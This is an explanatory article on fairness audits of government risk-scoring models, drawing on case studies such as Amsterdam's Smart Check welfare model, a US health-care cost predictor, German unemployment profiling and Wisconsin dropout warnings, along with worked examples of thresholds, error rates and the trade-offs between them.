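In October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals had been upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. It gave no rates for any protected characteristic. The reply and the fairness assessment can both be accurate, because the advances model sends requests to staff who decide on payment.

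DWP is now testing AI for a larger task. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a model would identify existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all decisions. These reviews check people who already depend on the payments. If the department assesses the new model with the same two ratios, it will again fail to measure how many genuine claimants in each group are reviewed. It can avoid this by recording referrals and outcomes for each group and for a random sample from the first day of the trial.

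### Amsterdam: a model designed to be fair

Amsterdam's Smart Check was meant to replace the first screening of welfare applications, in which a caseworker decides whether to send an application to investigators. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found something wrong, and less bias. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and gave it 15 pieces of information, such as assets and past benefits. It left out nationality, gender and age. Any application with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

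Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of applicants. The label was a judgement by staff, and the city admitted that it was open to interpretation.

Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports asked it to run tests on its own data and return the totals. The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were as follows.

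| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| Share of flags that are wrongful | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |

The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants was 29% on the false positive share, the measure the city had chosen. But among applicants who had done nothing to warrant an investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged.

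The false positive share and the false positive rate differ because the problem is very common in these data. Dividing the share by the rate gives the proportion of each group without the problem, which is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others, so the base rates are about 47% and 60%. If the base rates were closer to 7%, the two figures would be nearly the same. An auditor who sees such high base rates in test data should ask whether the data resemble the people the model will score.

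Flags on non-Dutch applicants were also more often correct, so these figures follow the same pattern as the Swedish figures for foreign background. They are compatible with a calibrated score, as long as the labels are right. If caseworkers had been more willing to label non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, both the base rate and the precision for that group would be too high.

### The reweighting

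The city tried to remove the gap by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among investigation-worthy applicants, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other applicants, it did the opposite.

A common version of the method chooses weights that give each group the overall base rate. For groups A and B, that rate is 14.6%, because 292 of their 2,000 combined members have the problem.

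| | People | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the problem | 181 | 0.81 | 146 |
| A, without it | 819 | 1.04 | 854 |
| B, with the problem | 111 | 1.32 | 146 |
| B, without it | 889 | 0.96 | 854 |

A model trained on the weighted cases learns from data in which group membership does not predict risk. If it can still identify members of A from other details, it will tend to give them lower scores than before and members of B higher ones, which narrows the gap in wrongful flags. But if A does have the problem more often, the new scores understate risk in A and overstate it in B, so the model is no longer calibrated within each group.

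In the city's test applications, non-Western applicants were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged before the weights were applied, and afterwards the false positive shares were almost the same. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the gap grew for full-time parents, who had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. The model did not have nationality as an input, so the weights could change its scores only through other information, which also describes parents.

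### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than the old process, and its flags were hardly more accurate. The original model's gaps between groups had also reversed, so the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

The threshold explains the first problem. About half the cases in the training data were labelled as deserving investigation, so a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of deserving it only in a similar population. If 7% of live applicants deserved investigation and nothing else had changed, the overall odds would be 0.07/0.93 instead of 1 to 1, or about 13 times lower. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 in the training data, so the odds at that score in the live population would be about 0.096, a risk of 9%.

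By the cost rule, flagging at a risk of 9% means treating the benefit of a correct flag as about ten times the harm of a wrongful one. The city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94 for flagged applicants to have at least the 56% risk that the score suggests. These numbers are rough because the 7% is the share of people caseworkers flagged, and some of those flags were wrong. But Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low, because wrongful flags had become much more common relative to missed cases.

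A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations and fewer wrongful flags in every group. A larger share of flags would probably have been correct, provided higher scores indicated higher risk. But a higher threshold would not have corrected scores that ranked Dutch applicants or women too high. If the likelihood ratio was monotone and the score was calibrated within each group, the same group would have had more wrongful flags at every threshold. Otherwise, a higher threshold might have closed the gap or reversed it again, and the city would have had to test several thresholds to find out.

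The cause of the reversal is harder to identify. The reweighting corrected for a difference between groups in old investigations. If the groups differed less among live applicants, the same correction would overstate the risk of Dutch applicants. The applicants or the caseworkers' judgements may also have changed since the earlier test. An auditor could test these explanations by running the original model on the pilot applications. If it still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, the reweighting would be the likely cause, but if it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often, the applicants or the judgements must have changed.

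Chance may also have contributed to the gap between women and men. If 1,600 applicants were split evenly between the two groups, a ratio of 1.22 between their false positive shares would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged at least about a fifth of all applicants. Lighthouse Reports found substantially higher false positive shares for Dutch than for immigrant applicants, but that gap also needs a confidence interval.

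The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. Staff had wanted another year to improve the model. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. Applications went back to caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Measuring the old process before trying to replace it was unusual and useful, but the city made no comparable effort to correct that process afterwards.

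The model's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use but omits the pilot's results. The entry still includes the city's pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Must narrowing one gap widen another?

Lighthouse Reports argues that Amsterdam faced a mathematical trap because, when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will always increase the gap in precision, in selection rates or in both. This claim goes further than Chouldechova's theorem, which rules out closing all the gaps but not narrowing them all.

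As a counterexample, suppose the agency uses better records to build a more accurate model, which finds more of the cases in group B and wrongly flags fewer people in both A and B.

| | Old model: A | Old model: B | Better model: A | Better model: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 96 | 28 | 96 | 45 |
| Wrongful flags | 104 | 32 | 64 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 6% | 16% | 7.5% |
| False positive rate | 12.7% | 3.6% | 7.8% | 3.4% |
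| False negative rate | 47% | 75% | 47% | 59% |
| Precision | 48% | 47% | 60% | 60% |

The base rates are still 18.1% and 11.1%, yet every gap has narrowed, whether measured as a difference or a ratio. The false positive rates, for example, now differ by 4.4 points instead of 9.1, and their ratio has fallen from 3.5 to 2.3. The theorem still holds, because the error rates remain unequal.

Gaps between groups, measured in percentage points, can shrink together even without a better model. Raising the shared threshold from 40% to 60% cuts the difference in false positive rates from 9.1 to 3.0 points and the difference in selection rates from 14 to 6 points, and it makes precision equal. However, the ratios between the groups' false positive rates and between their selection rates both rise, and the model misses many more fraud cases.

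Lighthouse Reports saw a real conflict in Amsterdam, but it came from the way the city closed the gap. Flags on Dutch applicants were already less precise before the reweighting. Raising their scores would tend to add lower-risk Dutch applicants to the flagged group, while lowering the scores of non-Dutch applicants would remove those whose scores had barely been high enough to be flagged. Precision would then fall for Dutch applicants and rise for the others, which fits the wider precision gap that Lighthouse Reports found.

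Separate thresholds have the same effect in the worked example. With thresholds of 60% for A and 40% for B, the false positive rates are almost equal, at 3.9% and 3.6%, and the selection rates move closer together, to 8% and 6%. But precision is now 60% in A and 47% in B. An agency that shifts flags from one group to another without improving its predictions will often face this trade-off. If the agency tells an auditor that the remaining gap was mathematically unavoidable, the auditor should ask which better data, targets and models the agency tried first.

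## Setting thresholds for scarce help

Suppose the office uses its model to fill 260 places on a support programme instead of to choose people to inspect. Everyone who scores 40% or more gets a place, so 200 places go to group A and 60 to group B. The scores and the threshold are the same as before, but B is now the group at a disadvantage. The programme reaches 96 of the 181 people in need in A (53%) and only 28 of the 111 in B (25%). B still has the lower false positive rate, at 3.6% against 12.7%, but this is no longer an advantage, because people flagged by mistake now get support instead of an inspection.

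| Threshold | Places | Share of those in need reached: A | Share of those in need reached: B | Ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 27% | 11% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 260 | 53% | 25% | 2.1 |
| 20% | 600 | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 92% | 77% | 1.2 |

The share reached is 100% minus the false negative rate. When the programme grows from 100 places to 260, it reaches more people in both groups, but the gap between them widens from 16 to 28 percentage points. Beyond 260 places, the gap narrows again.

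Of the 260 places, 136 go to people who would have managed without one. The 104 wasted places in A would be enough for all 83 people in need whom the model misses in B.

### A health-care model that predicted spending

These percentages are only as reliable as the record of who needs help. American hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from a large academic hospital.

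The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked their own doctors to consider enrolling them if their scores were above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, anaemia and high blood pressure than white patients with the same score.

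The model predicted each patient's medical spending in the following year without using race. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap. Poor patients can struggle to get to a doctor even with insurance, and Black patients may trust doctors less or receive different treatment from them.

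To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, one at a time, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These swaps relied on patients' actual illnesses, which no model can predict perfectly. When the researchers trained new models on different targets, the change was smaller, though still large. Commentators often present the larger change from the swaps as the result of giving the model a better target, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) do in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*.

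| Target of the new model | Black share of patients above the 97th percentile | Share of all spending these patients account for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from spending to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way also accounted for less of the spending, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money.

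Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. A trial version that predicted a combination of health and spending reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

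### Why a test against spending finds nothing

The model looked fair when judged on cost, the outcome it was built to predict. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the score was roughly calibrated in both groups. Comparing selection rates would not have helped either, because an auditor could have concluded that the model favoured Black patients. They accounted for 12% of the records and 17.7% of those above the enrolment threshold, so the model selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients.

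Error rates have the same weakness if the auditor calculates them from spending. Suppose each of two groups has 100 seriously ill people. All 100 in the first group have high costs, but only 60 in the second do, because the other 40 cannot get appointments. A model that predicted high costs perfectly would flag 100 people in the first group and 60 in the second. Its false positive and false negative rates would be zero in both groups, although it would miss 40% of the ill people in the second. The auditor would not count those 40 people as missed cases because their spending was low.

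Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. An auditor of any support model should also look for a second measure of need, preferably one that depends less on how much service people have already received. For example, *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* notes that a spell of unemployment in German records can end because someone found a job or because they stopped dealing with the employment service. If members of one group give up on the service more often, the records will make that group look less in need of it.

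Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend asking who chose the target and which alternatives they considered. Those would have been the right questions to ask about the health-care model before anyone calculated an error rate.

### More places or a better model

An agency that is missing people in need can improve its model or pay for more places. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) offers a way to compare the two. It defines a system's value as the share of the worst-off people whom the agency selects. In the example, the programme reaches 124 of the 292 people in need, so its value is 42%.

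With 100 more places, the office could take 100 of the 340 people who score 20%. About 20 of them would be in need, which would raise the value to 49%. Finding 20 more people in need without adding places would require raising the model's precision from 48% to 55%.

The prediction-access ratio compares these gains for equal steps. Let *V* be the value, *α* the share of the population the agency can serve, and *R*² the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, which is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. For a step of size *Δ*,

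ratio = [*V*(*α* + *Δ*, *R*²) − *V*(*α*, *R*²)] / [*V*(*α*, *R*² + *Δ*) − *V*(*α*, *R*²)]

If the ratio is above 1, adding places for another 1% of the population gains more than raising *R*² by one percentage point. The better choice also depends on the cost of each step, and these costs may differ greatly. If the ratio is 3, adding the places is better value unless it costs more than three times as much as raising *R*².

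Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues worked out when places win, assuming that outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves. For small steps, the ratio is at least 1 in either of these situations:

- The agency has no more places than there are people in need, those people make up between 3% and 50% of the population, and the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation.
- The agency can serve up to half the population, at least 15% of people are in need, and the model explains between 20% and 50% of the variation.

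The ratio becomes very large when places are very scarce. If 15% of people are in need and the agency can serve 3%, it can reach only a fifth of those in need, even with a perfect model. Improving prediction helps most when the current model is little better than guessing, or when it is nearly perfect and the number of places matches the number of people in need.

The researchers then tested this on 553,980 spells of unemployment in Germany between 2010 and 2015. About 15% lasted more than a year, the legal definition of long-term unemployment. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind. When the model was used to allocate places for 10% of job seekers, the places reached 28% of the long-term unemployed. Places for 25% reached 56%, and reaching three-quarters would take places for about 40%. A much simpler model,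 small enough to print on one sheet of paper, reduced the value by only 1% to 8%.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, a later study of German records, found that most of what the model could learn came from a person's past dealings with the employment agency. Adding other types of administrative data made little difference. An agency with similar records might therefore do more good by adding caseworkers than by signing another data-sharing agreement.

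The value covers everyone together, so a fairness audit that relies on it alone can miss differences between groups. In the example, the overall 42% combines 53% in A and 25% in B. Suppose a better model found 20 more people in need, all of them in A. The value would rise to 49%, as it did with the 100 extra places, but the programme would reach 64% of those in need in A and still only 25% in B. With the extra places, it would reach about 60% in A and 33% in B, because 41 of the 100 places would go to B. The auditor should therefore calculate the value for each group before and after any proposed change.

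### Cut-offs for German job seekers

Employment services do not always help the people with the highest risk scores. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* tested three policies on 89,710 unemployment spells that began in 2016. The policies gave support to people with scores in the top 10%, the top 25% or the middle 50%. The table shows how far the selection rates of women and non-Germans were above or below those of men and Germans under the study's most accurate model. The first row gives the actual difference in long-term unemployment.

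| | Women compared with men, in points | Non-Germans compared with Germans, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployed | +1 | −2 |
| Support for the top 10% | +3 | −6 |
| Support for the top 25% | +7 | −12 |
| Support for the middle 50% | −3 | +23 |

Non-Germans were less likely than Germans to get support when it went to people with the highest scores, and much more likely when it went to people with middle scores. The model used neither sex nor nationality. Among highly educated people, the gap between Germans and non-Germans was smaller, but it still reversed between the two policies.

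The last two rows also imply that non-Germans are 11 points less likely than Germans to be in the bottom quarter of scores, because the differences across the top 25%, the middle 50% and the bottom 25% must add up to zero. Like group D in the earlier example, non-Germans are less likely to score at either end of the scale and more likely to score in the middle. The likelihood ratio is therefore not monotone, so an auditor cannot assume that the gap in errors would keep its direction if the agency changed its threshold.

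These are selection rates, so they do not show how many non-Germans who needed support missed out. Non-Germans were 2 points less likely to become long-term unemployed, which would explain part of the 12-point gap under the top-25% policy, but probably not most of it. In *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, the published version of the study, Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024) added false negative rates and found that the models could be considerably less accurate for vulnerable groups than for job seekers as a whole.

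Errors can also favour disadvantaged groups. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier study of the Flemish employment service, whose model wrongly rated migrants, disabled people and older job seekers as high-risk more often than others. The service used the scores to decide whom to contact first, so the people it wrongly flagged were called earlier.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

In 2012, Wisconsin's education department began scoring pupils on how likely they were to finish high school on time. The system used more than 40 pieces of information. It labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk, and the department advised schools to attend to these pupils first. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 pupils to see whether the warnings were accurate and whether they helped.

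The system's risk labels were accurate in the sense that pupils with lower-risk labels were more likely to graduate on time. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk did so, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. But the scores were miscalibrated, and by different amounts for different groups. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, the system gave white pupils a predicted chance of about 35% and non-white pupils about 60%. A school that helped pupils with the lowest predicted chances first would therefore have helped these white pupils before non-white pupils who were just as likely to graduate.

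Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the high-risk label helped by comparing pupils just on either side of the cut-off. These pupils are almost alike apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably due to how schools responded to the label. Pupils just inside the high-risk category were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate, but the 95% interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6 points. The label may have made a useful difference or none. The system ran until 2023, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received in response to it. Without those records, even a clear effect would not have shown schools which kind of help to repeat.

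The researchers also compared a model trained on all the available information with a much simpler one trained only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets, average test scores and local incomes. Of the 11% of pupils rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time when the full model was used and 68% when the school-based one was. Roughly 10% of Wisconsin's pupils do not graduate on time, so flagging the top 11% would reach about 43% of them with the full model and about 35% with the school-based one.

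The full model is clearly better by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' measure, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference hardly matters. If help raises any pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to 4,400 pupils produces 220 more graduates whichever model chose them. The school-based method is also cheaper, and it suits help that benefits a whole school, such as smaller classes. But it overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. The full model gave about 10% of pupils less than a 90% chance of graduating when the school-based model did not count them as high-risk.

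The argument depends on help working equally well for both sets of pupils, which the researchers could not test. The pupils selected by the school-based model had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help. The researchers also caution that the result reflects Wisconsin's segregated school districts and may not hold elsewhere.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that wrongly selecting someone for help does no harm, but pupils might disagree. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former Milwaukee pupil objected that listing children as high-risk labels them before they have had a chance. An auditor should ask who sees the label and whether a school could offer the same help without it.

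### Need and benefit

The benefit of a place is the difference between what would happen to a person with it and without it, and this difference may not be largest for the person at highest risk. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the sickest patients will gain most from extra care. Austria's proposed system for job seekers instead concentrated support on people with middling prospects, on the assumption that those with the best prospects would find work anyway. It mostly referred those with the worst prospects to an outside institution.

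Which approach helps more people depends on how well the help works at each level of risk. Suppose the office in the example can either give its 260 places to everyone who scores 40% or more, or replace the 100 people who score 60% with 100 of those who score 20%. The table compares the results under two assumptions. In the first, the programme solves the problem for 25% of those in need at every score. In the second, it solves the problem for 10% of those in need who score 60%, 25% of those who score 40% and 50% of those who score 20%.

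| Who gets the 260 places | People in need reached | Problems solved, same success rate at every score | Problems solved, lower success rate at high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 60% and 40% | 124 | 31 | 22 |
| Scores of 40%, and some of 20% | 84 | 21 | 26 |

In the last column, the second policy solves more problems, although it reaches far fewer people in need. It also gives group B about 81 places instead of 60. The risk scores are the same in both columns, so the office could not find out which policy does more good by testing the scores for accuracy or fairness.

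Even if the office knew the success rates, it would still have to decide how much extra weight to give the worst-off. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* simulates a cash-transfer programme using a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households and shows that the best way to spend the budget can depend heavily on that weight. When the goal is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, the best plan is to expand data collection and the number of recipients together. The paper then applies a standard formula from development economics that values the same small payment eight times as highly for a household with half the consumption. Under that formula, much of the early budget should go on data, because it matters more to tell the poorest households from the merely poor.

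An auditor cannot decide for the agency whether to give priority to the people who will gain most. Doing so makes the best use of each place, but it can abandon people whose problems are hardest to solve, including people whom employers discriminate against. Critics of the Austrian system made this objection because women, older people and people with health problems were more likely to have low predicted prospects. The Austrian employment service denied that the system discriminated.

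A programme can also reach both groups equally but benefit one less. Suppose it reached 53% of those in need in each group, but taught its courses in a language that many members of B spoke poorly. The model would pass a test on false negative rates even though B gained little. To detect this, the agency has to record what help each person received and compare similar people with and without it, separately for each group. It could compare people just above and below the threshold, as in Wisconsin, but this measures the effect only for people near the cut-off and requires many of them. The Wisconsin estimate used 1,888 pupils and still had an interval nearly 14 points wide, which would have been wider if the pupils had been split by group.

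## Ways to narrow a gap and what they cost

When an agency has a fixed number of checks or places, taking some from one group usually means giving them to another. The size of the trade-off depends on how many it moves and how much the people who gain them differ in risk from those who lose them. Better predictions or more staff can ease this trade-off, but both cost money.

### Moving the common threshold

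The simplest change is to raise the shared threshold. In the worked example, raising it from 40% to 60% spares 72 honest people in group A and 24 in group B from wrongful flags. The agency gives up 64 cases but loses nothing by its own valuation, which assigns those cases a total value of 96 and the 96 avoided flags a total harm of 96. People with the same score still get the same treatment, regardless of group.

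This shrinks the difference between the false positive rates without eliminating it, but raises the ratio between them. The office also finds 60 cases instead of 124, which matters if it has undervalued correct flags.

An agency short of staff may be unable to lower its threshold. Singh and colleagues found that once staffing determines the threshold, giving more weight to the gap between groups often changes nothing. They conclude that capacity limits must take priority over fairness goals. That follows only if the budget is fixed and every group must have the same threshold.

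### Separate thresholds for each group

Suppose the office must make 260 checks and wants equal false positive rates. Let *x* be the share of A's 120 people with a score of 40% whom it checks, and *y* the share of B's 140 people with a score of 20%. It also checks everyone with a higher score in each group. The number of checks and the equal rates give two equations:

120*x* + 140*y* = 120

(32 + 72*x*)/819 = (32 + 112*y*)/889

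The solution is *x* = 54% and *y* = 40%, with the office choosing at random within each score.

| | One threshold of 40% | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Checks, A and B | 200 and 60 | 144 and 116 |
| Cases found | 124 | 113 |
| Wrongful flags, A and B | 104 and 32 | 71 and 77 |
| False positive rate, A and B | 12.7% and 3.6% | 8.6% and 8.6% |
| False negative rate, A and B | 47% and 75% | 59% and 65% |
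| Precision, A and B | 48% and 47% | 51% and 34% |

The change moves 56 checks from people in A with a risk of 40% to people in B with a risk of 20%. Each moved check finds 0.2 fewer cases on average, so the office finds about 11 fewer cases and wrongly flags 11 more people. About 33 honest people in A are no longer checked, while 45 honest people in B now are. By the agency's own valuation, the net benefit of the checks falls from 50 to 22.

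People with equal scores no longer get equal treatment. The office checks everyone in B with a score of 40%, but only about half of the people in A with that score. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) makes this objection to separate thresholds in general. Filbert, the student who got the wrong grade, had a weak complaint because the grader would have marked his paper the same way in the other section. An honest member of B with a score of 20% has a stronger complaint, because the office would never have checked them if they were in A.

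The argument for separate thresholds is that they give honest people in both groups the same risk of a pointless inspection. An agency has to decide whether that matters more than treating people with equal scores equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who generally favour a single threshold, accept that wider effects can justify different standards. For example, a bank might lend more readily to one group to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and a college might value a diverse student body.

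The office can equalise false positive rates with less loss if it does not have to use all its staff. With thresholds of 60% for A and 40% for B, it makes 140 checks, finds 76 cases and wrongly flags 32 people in each group. The false positive rates are almost equal, and no honest member of B is worse off than under the common threshold. The net benefit is still 50, because the checks it drops were worth no more than they cost. But 48 people in A with the problem go undetected, although the office still checks people in B with the same score.

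Separate thresholds also require the agency to know each person's group when it makes the decision, and the law may forbid it to use that information.

### How large the cost is in practice

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of equalizing error rates for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, using their own risk model and assuming that judges detain 30% of defendants. With a single threshold, judges would detain 32% of the Black defendants and 14% of the white defendants who would not commit a violent crime. If separate thresholds for each group equalized these rates, 14% of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom a single threshold would release, and released defendants would commit an estimated 7% more violent crime. The effects are similar in the worked example, where 21% of the checks go to people whom the common threshold would not flag and missed cases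 rise by 7%, from 168 to 179.

Other evidence suggests that the cost can be close to zero. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined four support problems with limited places:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of rented housing in San Jose, California
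- help for the 10,000 pupils most likely to drop out of school in one part of El Salvador
- advice for 1,000 school fundraising projects at risk of failing, a programme the researchers imagined using public data

For each problem, the researchers used past data to work out how many places each group needed for the programme to reach the same share of people in need in every group. They then gave those places to the highest-scoring members of each group in a later period, and repeated the test over several periods. Testing on later periods matters because thresholds that equalize past rates may not equalize future ones.

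Before the adjustment, the models favoured one group in every setting. In Kansas, the share of people in need whom the model found was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and among pupils in El Salvador the disparity reached 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities, while precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings. The changes in precision were not statistically significant (*p*-values from 0.47 to 0.84). This does not prove that there was no loss of precision, but the estimated changes are small. One percentage point is 5 of the 500 people in Kansas, or 100 of the 10,000 pupils in El Salvador.

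The same remedy lowers precision much more in the worked example. To reach 38% of the people in need in each group, the office would have to move 69 of its 260 places from A to B. It would then reach 110 people in need instead of 124, and precision would fall from 47.7% to 42.4%. This 5.3-point fall equals the share of places moved (27%) times the difference in risk between those who lose places and those who gain them (20 points). If that difference were only 3 points, moving the same number of places would lower precision by 0.8 points.

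Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the difference was small in their projects because places were scarce, which put the threshold high on the list, where many people just above and just below it were in need. They expect a larger difference where places are less scarce or where a model predicts much worse for one group, but they did not test these explanations. The scores may also have understated risk in the groups the models missed. If so, moving places towards those groups would do little harm or even help. An auditor can check this by comparing outcomes close to the threshold.

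One research team produced all four studies, but it did three of them with government agencies, whose real staffing and budget limits determined the number of places. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) argues that the benchmark datasets usually used to test such methods often lack these constraints.

*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* proves that, even when places are scarce, there is no upper limit on the loss from reaching the same share of people in need in each group if an agency knows much more about one group than the other. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 100 of them in need, and the agency has 20 places. Detailed records identify 20 people in need in one group with certainty. The other group has no useful records, so everyone in it has a score of 10%. Giving all the places to the first group reaches 20 people in need.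 To reach equal shares, the agency must give about 18 places to the second group, and it then reaches fewer than 4 people in need in total.

A milder rule proposed in the paper compares each group's result with the result if that group received every place. All 20 places would reach 20 people in need in the first group and 2 in the second. Under this rule, each group gets 10 places and the programme reaches 11 people in need. The loss from equal shares therefore depends heavily on how well the model can identify people in need in each group, and an auditor should test this before relying on the results from Kansas or El Salvador.

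Evidence from consumer credit falls between these extremes. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) found that people who would repay their debts were about 6 percentage points less likely to pass a single threshold if they lived in a lower-income area. Separate thresholds greatly reduced the gap but also approved more people who later defaulted, which can hurt both borrower and lender. Introducing a more accurate model at the same time lessened this drawback.

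### Equalizing both kinds of error

Setting a separate threshold for each group can usually equalize one error rate, but rarely both. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to equalize both by post-processing, or adjusting the decisions after the model is trained. The agency may set two thresholds in a group. It flags everyone above the upper one and nobody below the lower one, and uses a weighted coin toss for those in between. Equalizing only one rate needs no coin toss if scores vary continuously, but the worked example needs one because many people share each score.

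When both error rates must be equal across groups, each group limits the combinations that the other can have. With 260 checks in the example, the best combination available to both groups is a false positive rate of 9.0% with 36% of cases found. The office can do no better in B, but in A it could find 42% of cases at the same false positive rate, so it has to find fewer there on purpose. One way is to check everyone in A who scores 60%, but only 23% of those who score 40% and 16% of those who score 20%. The office then finds about 105 cases in total, compared with 113 when only the false positive rates are equal.

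Hardt and colleagues found a similar pattern in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The table shows how much of the maximum profit a lender would keep under each rule.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for every racial group | 99.3% |
| Same chance of a loan for people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Same chance for people who would repay, and same chance for people who would default | 80.2% |
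| Same share of each group gets a loan | 69.8% |

Equalizing error rates across groups can leave every group worse off. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) used COMPAS data to compare a method that equalizes groups' overall error rates with one that minimizes the highest group error rate. The first method gave every group an error rate of 38% to 39%, while the second gave rates from 29.5% to about 32.5%.

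No method can entirely avoid this loss of accuracy. *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) derives an upper limit on the accuracy of any model whose error rates must be nearly equal across groups. The limit depends on how much the groups differ statistically. Agencies can also adjust the training, as Amsterdam did with its reweighting. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) found that methods that build fairness into training can be more accurate than post-processing, but usually narrow the gap less.

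Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when an agency can no longer improve its data. They also argue that requiring equal error rates gives the decision-maker a reason to improve its predictions, because a lender that predicts badly for a minority loses profit. This incentive is weaker for a public office with a fixed number of places. If it predicts badly for B, some people in A lose their places, but the office's budget stays the same.

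### Keeping the score calibrated

Officials who see scores as well as flags need the scores to mean the same thing in each group. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) asked how far error rates can be equalized between groups if the score must stay calibrated. They measured errors by average scores instead of flags, so a group's false positive rate is the average score of its honest members. Under this definition, a calibrated score can equalize only one measure of error between groups with different base rates, unless prediction is perfect.

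One method makes the score less accurate for the group with the smaller error. It picks some members of that group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because people chosen at random have the predicted outcome, on average, as often as the group as a whole.

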